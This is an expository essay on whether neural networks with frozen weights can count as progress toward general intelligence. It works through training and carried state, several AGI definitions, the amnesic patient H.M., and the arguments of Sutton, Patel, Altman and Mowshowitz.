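# Whether neural networks trained once and then frozen can count as progress toward general intelligence

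## What it means for a network to be trained offline and frozen

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples. In most of the large AI models in use at the end of 2026, the weights are then frozen, so neither a conversation with the model nor a week of work by it changes them. Some researchers conclude that such models are not on a path to general intelligence, roughly the ability to take up the whole range of intellectual work that people can. They argue that frozen networks don't keep learning as they work, as people do. Other researchers reply that the same kind of optimisation underlies every learning system, including brains, and that a network with fixed weights can itself learn.

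The usual description of these models, "trained offline and then frozen", combines several claims about where the training data came from and what happens after release. All of these claims were true of the language models of 2020, but some no longer are, and how far the objection applies depends on which ones.

### Weights, forward passes and gradient descent

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer gives a probability for each token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights.

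Training adds a correction. After a forward pass the training program computes a loss, L, which measures how far the output was from the right one. For a language model L is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; if it was 0.9, about 0.1. The program then works out the gradient, ∇L, which lists for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance the other way:

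w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for all the weights together, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its output is w times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 10, and w starts at 3, so the forward pass gives 6. With squared error as the loss, L = (6 − 10)² = 16, and the slope of L with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w becomes 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The next forward pass gives 7.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Training a large model repeats this step many times on batches of examples, updating billions of weights at once.

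When the developers stop, what they have is a file of numbers. Using the model means running forward passes with that file and skipping the correction. The output still varies from moment to moment, because the input does: the model produces a token, the software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. Let x be the new input, y the output, and s the carried state, meaning everything other than weights that the system keeps from one step to the next. A system in use computes

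(y, s′) = f_w(x, s)

where s′ is the new carried state. Freezing holds w constant. It puts no limit on how s develops, and in current systems s can be very large.

Much of the dispute is over whether changes in s count as learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic explainer from the publication Transformer in January 2026, equates learning with what happens "when a model updates its weights". By that definition a frozen network cannot learn, whatever it writes in its notes, and there is nothing left to investigate. It is safer to state which of w and s changed before arguing about whether to call the change learning.

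### How developers make and run a 2026 language model

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce its errors. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers one of the strongest models of that year, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, more than a million hours each of audio and video, and a web crawl that runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic describes a similar mix of public, private and machine-written data in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

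The archive a network learns from can grow as earlier models add to it. OpenAI had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 write part of the training data for Astra. It also used people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings.

Reinforcement learning follows, and here the network makes its own data. It attempts a task, say fixing a fault in a program, and a grader scores the attempt; the grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest scheme the update is

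w ← w + η(R − b)∇log p_w(a)

where a is the attempt, p_w(a) the probability that the network produces it, R its score and b the average score on that task. An attempt that beats the average becomes likelier, and a worse one less likely. This is still a gradient step. The difference is that the data do not exist until the network acts, and that they change as the network changes. Developers choose the tasks and the graders in advance, but they cannot write down the dataset in advance.

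Laboratories disclose little about how much of a model's training takes this form. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and its safety overview for the model also mentions grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic writes more loosely of "post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. Neither company gives proportions in these documents, so outsiders cannot quantify how far a current model is a product of collected text.

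During training, Anthropic saves snapshots of the weights, tests several of them and releases a final one. Developers could keep updating the weights after release, but they choose to freeze them, partly for security and stability. As Transformer explains, malicious users could steer a model that updated on every piece of feedback, and well-meaning ones might erode what it learned in training. Developers also freeze models so that they can test them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluation results apply to the product only while it has the same weights that the evaluators tested.

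After release, the weights run inside a harness, the software that controls what goes into the model, what the system keeps and what it can do. The harness can strongly affect how the system behaves. For example, the Claude products Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but respond differently to some requests in biology and cybersecurity, because Anthropic puts stricter safeguards around Fable.

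The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. The harness fills it with the user's request, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a web search or a program it ran. Windows have grown long, and OpenAI tested how well Astra retrieves information from them. Eight similar items were scattered through a text, and the model had to reproduce a particular one. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of about 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a passage is a much narrower skill than getting better at a job by reading it, but a system that can't find the passage is unlikely to learn from it.

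Long jobs fill even a window of that size. The common remedy has been compaction, in which the system replaces the long context with a shorter summary. OpenAI concedes that each compaction can drop details about "why a fix failed or how a component behaves", which a human engineer would typically remember from one day to the next. With Astra, it introduced an alternative in Codex. The model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes, such as a test result. OpenAI launched this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

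Chat products also keep state between conversations. According to Transformer, when Claude appears to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database of stored chat information, much as it would read an attached file.

How much a system gains from carried state depends in turn on its weights. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire in 2026, access to persistent files improved its performance three times more than it did for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Both models' weights were frozen while they played, so whatever made Fable 5 better at using files was in place before the first game.

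### Four properties that the phrase runs together

Someone who calls a system "offline-trained and frozen" may have any of these in mind:

- The developers collected all the data before training began.
- The learner did not act to obtain the data.
- The weights stay fixed while the system is in use.
- Nothing carries over from one session to the next.

Strictly, "offline training" covers the two statements about data, and "frozen" covers only the one about weights. Writers often add the statement about sessions, as when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes of deployed models that "The weights are fixed. Every interaction starts fresh." The second sentence does not follow from the first, because it is true of a bare model but not of the same model with a database of past chats attached.

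Each of the four properties can hold while the other three fail, though the examples are slightly unusual. For instance, a warehouse robot's makers might record a year of its trial and error, stop collecting data, and begin training on that log. They put the robot to work before training ends and load newer weights every night. The robot also keeps a file on which shelves stick. One property holds because all the data was collected before training began. The other three fail because the robot acted to produce that data, its weights change during use, and it carries information over from earlier work.

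A network can have fixed weights, learn from data it did not act to obtain, or carry nothing over from one use to the next, and each of these can be true without the other two. A weather-forecasting network that updates each evening on the day's measurements doesn't act to obtain its data, because forecasts don't change the weather. But its weights keep changing as new data arrive during use, and it keeps past readings on file. A chess program that trained entirely by playing itself and now runs unchanged has fixed weights, but its own moves produced its training data, and it keeps a growing file on its regular opponents. A program that trains on its own moves during a match carries nothing over if its operators then erase everything and restore the original weights, even though its weights changed during the match.

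Real systems are mixtures. The table scores five learners: GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model from 2020; the Deep Q-network, DeepMind's system that learned Atari games by trial and error, while it is still training; AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, as it competed online in 2019; a 2026 agent with notes and files; and a person. A "session" is a conversation or task for the language models and a single game for the game-playing systems.

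| Learner | Data all collected in advance | Learner did not act to obtain them | Weights fixed in use | Nothing carried over between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep Q-network, still training | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaStar, in competition | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 agent with notes and files | In part | In part | Yes | No |
| Person | No | No | No | No |

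The Deep Q-network stores its recent play in a memory and draws training examples from it, so both the memory and the altered weights carry over from one game to the next. AlphaStar's entry is "in part" because it first imitated recordings of human games and then played against versions of itself. People also learn from books that others wrote long before, but books are a small share of the information they take in, and the connections between their neurons never stop changing. On this crude scoring, a 2015-style Atari player shares more of these properties with a person than GPT-6 Astra does. Nobody would call the Atari player the more general intelligence, so the properties cannot by themselves measure progress.

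Objections to training on static data apply fully to GPT-3 but only partly to AlphaStar or a 2026 agent, while objections to fixed weights apply equally to all three. Critics who worry that experience after training is wasted have a clear case against GPT-3 and AlphaStar. Their case against the 2026 agent is harder to make, because they have to argue that its notes and files are a poor substitute for changed weights.

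### Whether the weights really stay fixed

The "yes" in the weights column for 2026 agents has less documentation behind it than one might expect. The most explicit laboratory statement is an old one from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded" and that every server reads the same frozen copy. Anthropic's documents from late 2026 are consistent with this but do not repeat it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again presents two products built on one underlying model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of the system card, found no meaningful change in its account of training.

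European rules provide a more direct check. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission tells companies to give the date of their latest training data and to indicate whether the model is "continuously trained on new or dynamic data after this date". OpenAI answers that it collected some of the data for Astra as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the European market on 3 September, and does not mention continuous training. In its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) gives a cutoff of January 2025 and adds that it "may periodically update models after this date", which could mean anything from a new version every few months to more frequent updates.

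An omission on a form is weak evidence, but a company that kept training a released model on new data would have more paperwork to file. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, further training that alters the content of the summary requires an update every six months, or sooner if the change is material. The Commission also distinguishes between w and s, as the equations above do. Companies don't have to disclose material that a model takes in while operating, for instance through document retrieval, "unless the model actively learns from this input data".

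"Trained once on a static dataset" describes GPT-3 well but not GPT-6 Astra, which learned partly from its own attempts and partly from text that its predecessors wrote. "Weights fixed in use" is still mostly accurate, although some products do update weights, and a model's weights stay fixed only until its maker releases the next version. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Claude Fable 5.1.

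## General intelligence as a set of abilities and as the capacity to learn

Researchers use "general intelligence" to mean either the range of things a system can do or how well it learns to do things it couldn't do before. Whether a system with fixed weights could be generally intelligent depends partly on which of these they mean.

Psychologists disagreed about whether intelligence is a set of abilities or the capacity to learn long before language models existed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed their definitions, including one that counts "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence and another that equates intelligence with "the capacity to acquire capacity". They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished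 fluid intelligence, the flexible ability to deal with problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Frozen language models plainly have a lot of crystallised intelligence.

An early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from 1997, required both a set of abilities and the capacity to learn. As quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it described systems that rival the human brain and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Later authors have mostly emphasised either abilities or learning.

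### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition considers only results, so a system that did most paid work better than people would qualify even if it were frozen. The ability to keep learning would not be enough without that level of performance.

Learning matters indirectly, because many jobs depend on things nobody wrote down before the worker started, such as which supplier is always late. If frozen systems can't learn such things, they will fail at a good deal of work. A system whose makers had to retrain it whenever a client changed its procedures would also arguably not be "highly autonomous", but the charter gives no test for autonomy.

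### Ten abilities, one of them the storage of new memories

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They reject economic value as the measure because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions. Instead, they test ten broad abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They adapt human tests for machines and weight each ability at 10%, so that a score of 100% means AGI.

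| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

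Both models scored zero on storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". In one of their tests, the examiner introduces several fictional people, each with a job and a hobby, and after 48 hours' worth of other experience asks which one is the botanist. In another, the system learns an arbitrary, named cipher and has to encrypt a message with it two days later. A system could pass these tests by any mechanism that preserved the information, whether or not its weights changed.

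The testing conditions are stricter. Examiners must ask their questions in a new session, so that a long context window cannot pass for long-term memory, and they must switch off external tools, with internet search given as the example. If a file of the model's own notes also counts as an external tool, every system that keeps its experience outside the weights and the current session scores zero, however well it works in practice. If it doesn't count, a 2026 agent might well pass the cipher test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, lists the treatment of memory among the choices that the framework leaves to the evaluator and that can change the verdict.

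Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the strict reading. They call long contexts and document retrieval "capability contortions", ways of using a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material. They also argue that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. The claims about long contexts are empirical and date from October 2025, so later systems could prove them wrong. As a remedy, they suggest that long-term memory "might" take the form of a module that continually adjusts the weights.

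Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom helped write the definition, are a little more definite in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They attribute the zeros to current models being "frozen" after training, and call a dedicated memory system essential, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". They expect that closing the gap will take one breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and probably no change of paradigm. So in their view, a frozen model can fail this definition and still be more than halfway to meeting it.

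How much the zero matters depends on the arithmetic. With equal weights, perfect storage would have lifted GPT-5 from 57% only to 67%, and a model with no storage at all could reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with that profile would suffer from a kind of "amnesia" that the total conceals, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average and replaces it with a family of averages:

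M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of their maximum. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and once p reaches 0, a single score of zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's result, averaged over values of p from −1 to 1, is about 24%. A reader who thinks good reasoning can make up for poor memory will prefer the 57%, and there is no neutral way to choose between the two figures.

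These figures don't include newer models. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its scores from the original table. The zeros are therefore evidence about the chat models of 2023 and 2025, but only weak evidence about agents that keep notes and files.

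### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, after allowing for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has built in before it meets the task, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those in practice. Chollet objects to treating skill at particular tasks as intelligence, and calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". With unlimited priors or practice, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any task even if it cannot generalise at all.

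Suppose two programs start with equal knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The faster learner is more intelligent on that task, although both now play equally well.

Applying this to a language model requires deciding whether its training data counts as experience or as priors. If the system under test is the network together with its training procedure, the more than 10 trillion tokens used to train GPT-6 Astra count as experience, and its efficiency appears far lower than a person's. If the system is the finished model, those tokens count as priors, and its experience is only what it encounters in use. In both cases, skills the model had before the test don't count toward its intelligence, but new ones it picks up through its context window and notes can.

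Fixed weights do not rule out the capacity to learn. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's current definition of AGI as a system that can acquire "any skill a human can" as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize's standard test lets a model carry notes forward as it plays. With a setup that preserved more of the model's reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on most levels. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI.

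Critics of frozen networks can still ask how long a skill has to last. People keep some skills for decades and build others on top of them, so "any skill a human can" arguably includes skills that take years to acquire. A model that works out a game in an afternoon and loses everything it learned when its notes are deleted has acquired something, but perhaps not a skill in the sense that people acquire one. Chollet's definition doesn't specify how long a skill must be retained, so an evaluator would have to decide.

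### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter also care about learning, but they measure it through its effects. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It is close to the computer scientist John McCarthy's formula, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which Richard Sutton, a prominent critic of frozen networks, also favours. Legg and Hutter turn their version into an equation:

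Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
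- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, and so lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue collects little reward in the others.

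An agent here is a fixed function from histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Legg and Hutter place no limits on its internal workings, and one of their examples illustrates the consequences for frozen networks. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, guessing one wins 32% of rounds and guessing two wins 64%, so a good player will notice the bias and switch to two.

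A programmer could build such a player in two ways. One version takes a gradient step after every toss, so its weights change. The other has frozen weights but adds each result to a note and reads the note before guessing. If both make the same guess after every possible sequence of tosses, they are the same π. They collect the same reward in every environment, so they have the same Υ.

A frozen network's next action depends on its weights w and its carried state s, which the network has built from the history. In a network that keeps training, the training rule computes the current weights from the initial weights and the history. In both cases, the starting point and the history together determine the probabilities of the next action. Because π contains only these probabilities, the measure cannot distinguish changing weights from carried state.

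Legg and Hutter's measure can penalise a system for losing track of what happened. They describe an environment that rewards an agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that bases its choice only on the latest observation cannot exploit this, so it deserves a lower score than one that also considers its last two actions. A frozen model is in the same position as the weaker agent if a crucial event has dropped out of its context window and is missing from its notes.

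The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by 2^(−K(μ)), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter explains that AIXI learns by eliminating hypotheses about its environment once they conflict with the history. Its rule for choosing actions never changes, and only the history grows. In the notation used for language models, w is constant and everything AIXI learns goes into s.

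On this measure, an agent with an unchanging rule can be intelligent, since the best possible agent, AIXI, has one. This answers a logical objection to frozen networks, but it is weak support for any actual model. AIXI remembers everything and reconsiders every hypothesis at every step, which no computer can do. A language model has a finite context window and limited computation for each token.

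*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, warns against carelessly comparing AIXI with a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network design together with its training procedure. Anyone who wants to compare AIXI with a finished model should first give AIXI the same training data. The report also lists the lack of continual learning among the clear practical limitations of today's models.

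Researchers also can't use Υ to determine whether a particular model has reached general intelligence. K is not computable, so they can only approximate the score, and agents' rankings can change with the choice of reference computer. The scale also doesn't define a human level. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in processing input from human senses.

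### The case of Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison (1926–2008), whom researchers long knew only as H.M., lost most of his ability to store new knowledge after brain surgery in 1953. To treat his severe epilepsy, the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on the inner part of both temporal lobes and destroyed much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of facts and events. The seizures eased, but according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Molaison could hold new information for only about 30 seconds.

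He could still name objects, hold a conversation and answer questions about facts he had learned long before, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71–72, slightly above the population average of 100, although the study is about deficits in his language. He could also still learn some things. He acquired new motor skills, and after walking from room to room every day he built a mental map of his house, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*.

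Defenders of frozen networks can cite Molaison as a counterexample. Few people would say that the operation ended his general intelligence, so a mind apparently doesn't have to store new facts to be generally intelligent. Another man, known as K.C., lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981, but *Memory as Social Glue* describes his overall intellectual ability as intact.

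Critics can answer that an IQ test was the wrong instrument. Legg and Hutter call standard intelligence tests static, meaning that they consist of one-off problems and do not directly measure how well someone learns over time. A man who reasons well but can't store new facts would be expected to score well on them. Critics can also point out that Molaison's memory system worked for the first quarter-century of his life, and that he was never really frozen. His motor learning and his map of the house show that his brain kept changing with experience.

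A third patient, Jon, suffered a lack of oxygen around birth and grew up with hippocampi about half the normal size. His memory for events is very poor, yet he attended a normal school until he was 18 and has a verbal IQ of 108. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* notes that he seems able to acquire new facts. Jon's case suggests that a person can become intelligent without normal memory for events, but he still seems to have stored knowledge along the way, as frozen networks did during training. The amnesic patients support the claim that intelligence, once acquired, can outlast much of the ability to add to it. They are much weaker evidence that a mind that has lost much of that ability could do everything people do over a working life.

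The comparison with AI is also inexact. GPT-6 Astra can retrieve details from contexts of up to a million tokens, and an agent can consult its files, whereas Molaison could retain new information for only half a minute. But a frozen network has no equivalent of the slow changes that let him learn new motor skills.

Molaison would show no deficit on the IQ test, but he would rate lower under the other definitions because of his performance, not because of anything about his neurons. He would lose most of the ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to memory storage. Under Chollet's definition, he would do badly at any skill that requires remembering new facts. In Legg and Hutter's environments, he would lose reward wherever success depended on something that happened minutes earlier. The same handicap would exclude him from much of the work that OpenAI's definition covers.

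### Which definitions decide the matter in advance

Under both OpenAI's and Chollet's definitions, the dispute over frozen networks depends on evidence. Under OpenAI's, researchers have to find out whether these systems can do jobs that take weeks or months to learn. Under Chollet's, they first have to agree on how long a new skill must last, then measure how much experience a frozen system needs to acquire it.

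For Hendrycks and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the rule about external tools covers the system's own notes and files. If it does, agents that depend on them fail by definition; otherwise, anyone could run the storage tests on a 2026 agent to see whether it passes.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalise a system for storing its experience outside its weights, so freezing a network's weights does not in itself lower its score. How high any frozen network would score remains open.

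If intelligence is the ability to learn, and learning is a change of weights, as Transformer defines it, then frozen networks are not intelligent by definition. But that gives no reason to expect a frozen system to fail at any particular task.

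## The argument that frozen networks are not on the path

Critics of frozen networks rarely rest their case on a definition. They expect these systems to fail at work that people can do, and they doubt that a larger network or better software around it would help. Put in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. General intelligence requires learning from one's own experience.
2. A frozen network does not learn from its own experience.
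3. Neither more scale nor additions around the network, such as notes and tools, can make up for that.
4. Therefore no frozen network will be a general intelligence.
5. Therefore frozen networks are not progress toward general intelligence.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps if "learning" means the same thing throughout. If learning means changing weights, step 2 is true by definition, but step 1 becomes a bold claim about how every general intelligence must work internally. If learning means getting better through experience by any mechanism, almost anyone can accept step 1, but an agent that improves by keeping notes looks like a counterexample to step 2. In both cases the critic also needs step 3, a claim about what engineers can achieve.

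Step 5 does not follow from step 4. A glider is not a powered aeroplane, yet the Wright brothers worked out how to steer in gliders before they added an engine. To reach step 5, a critic has to add a premise about progress, such as that a system counts as progress only if developers could extend it into a general intelligence. The critic then has to explain why developers couldn't extend a frozen network by letting its weights change again.

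### Sutton on goals and ground truth

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, Sutton says language models have no goal. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as one because the prediction doesn't affect which word comes next.

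Sutton adds that language models have no ground truth, meaning that nothing in their ordinary use settles whether what they just did was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. Someone learning how the world works can compare each prediction with what happens. A language model in conversation does not change in response to the user's reply, however unexpected the reply is.

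Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, and that models often notice halfway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again. Sutton answered that a system that doesn't adjust after an unexpected event never made a real prediction. He is right that the weights don't adjust, but the model's carried state can, because what the model writes next can depend on the unexpected event for as long as that event stays in its context window.

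The complaint about goals is weaker against models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, because a grader scores every attempt during that training. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case because a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof, whereas it has to learn those of an action in the physical world. Software work falls somewhere in between, since an agent can run its program and see what breaks but can't compute how a client will react to the result.

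Patel also asked why researchers shouldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle rules this out, but objected on historical grounds. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that make better use of growing computing power keep outperforming AI methods built on human knowledge. He expects the same to happen to language models, which absorb human knowledge on an enormous scale.

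Patel reads the history differently in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from human games and was already superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, was stronger. This suggests that a system that starts from human data can become very capable, even if one that doesn't may eventually surpass it.

The prediction that a continual learner would need no special training phase comes from Patel's summary of Sutton's view, and Sutton's later statements are milder. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Javed says that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as learning doesn't end there. Sutton imagines copying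 a robot that has already learned a great deal and letting the copy keep learning.

They are firmer about step 3. When an interviewer pointed out that today's assistants store memories and learn from context, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Javed allows that some of what a system learns can stay in its context, but insists that the weights must change too. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, so their brains revise something that had been true for decades. The example is good evidence of what brains can do, but weaker evidence that a machine would have to change its weights to do the same.

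This argument rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance.

Javed also argues that developers couldn't just unfreeze today's models. The algorithms that he and Sutton favour learn how to learn while they learn everything else, so developers would have to use them from the start of training. If Javed is right, the weights of GPT-6 Astra will not end up inside a general intelligence, though its training methods and hardware still might. Sutton himself calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and puts fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Since he thinks that neural networks have mastered about a fifth of the problem, he doesn't accept step 5 as it stands.

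### Patel and Altman on learning on the job

Patel came to the argument after being disappointed by language models in his own work. By June 2025, when his essay on the subject was published (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools with them for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten on tasks that should have suited them, and found that they did not improve. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and got better once he had shown it his own rewrites, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended. Patel thinks employees are valuable mainly because they build up this kind of context and learn from their failures.

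Patel's best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. In the version in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), a student who has never played tries the instrument, writes notes on what happened, and leaves. Another beginner reads the notes, tries, adds to them, and so on. Patel argues that no matter how many students do this, their notes would not let the next beginner play well on the first attempt. He expects the same of many workplace skills, and concludes that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do is write files for their next session.

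Playing the saxophone, the skill Patel chose, is unusually hard to put into words. Much office work is easier to write down, and an agent's files can also hold worked examples and programs. A new session of a language model starts with far more relevant knowledge than a child who has never held a saxophone. Patel's illustration is most convincing for skills that depend on many small adjustments, such as judging how a particular client likes to receive bad news.

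In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that the laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that there would be little point in training these skills in beforehand if a system that learns like a person were close. But a laboratory might expect such a system within a few years and still want a model that can use Excel now, so the spending is weaker evidence of its expectations than Patel suggests.

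Patel rejects step 5. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without them. Similarly, he argues, reinforcement learning could not have taught an untrained network to write whole applications, because the network would almost never succeed and so would have nothing to learn from. He also suggests adding continual learning to existing models by letting a model call a training program on itself as one of its tools, though he says he is agnostic about whether this would work.

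Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds a similar combination of views. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, he called the model "generally intelligent" but said it fell short of AGI, Windows Central reported. He said one of the big things it lacked was the ability to learn continuously from what it came across in use. He still described it as "a significant step along the path to AGI", according to Semafor. Altman had a product to promote, but his position is consistent, because a system can lack something essential to AGI and still be most of the way to it.

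### Whether a system can learn when its model does not

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes step 3. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the June 2025 essay, he agrees that continual learning remains unsolved. But he thinks users can get much of what Patel wants by improving the system around the model, for instance by supplying curated examples of Patel's rewrites at the start of every session. Patel had complained that a coding assistant would undo a hard-won optimisation after compaction, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as human programmers do, so that the assistant reads it whenever it opens the file.

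Mowshowitz also questions the saxophone lesson. Users of an AI system can give it hundreds of thousands of words of notes, let it build its own tools, and send the same "student" back in the same state as often as they like. He says that with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The language model would never have learned to play, but the system that contains it would have gained the skill, which is enough for an employer who only cares about the music. In this example, however, a person writes the program, and the critics ask whether the system could do so unaided.

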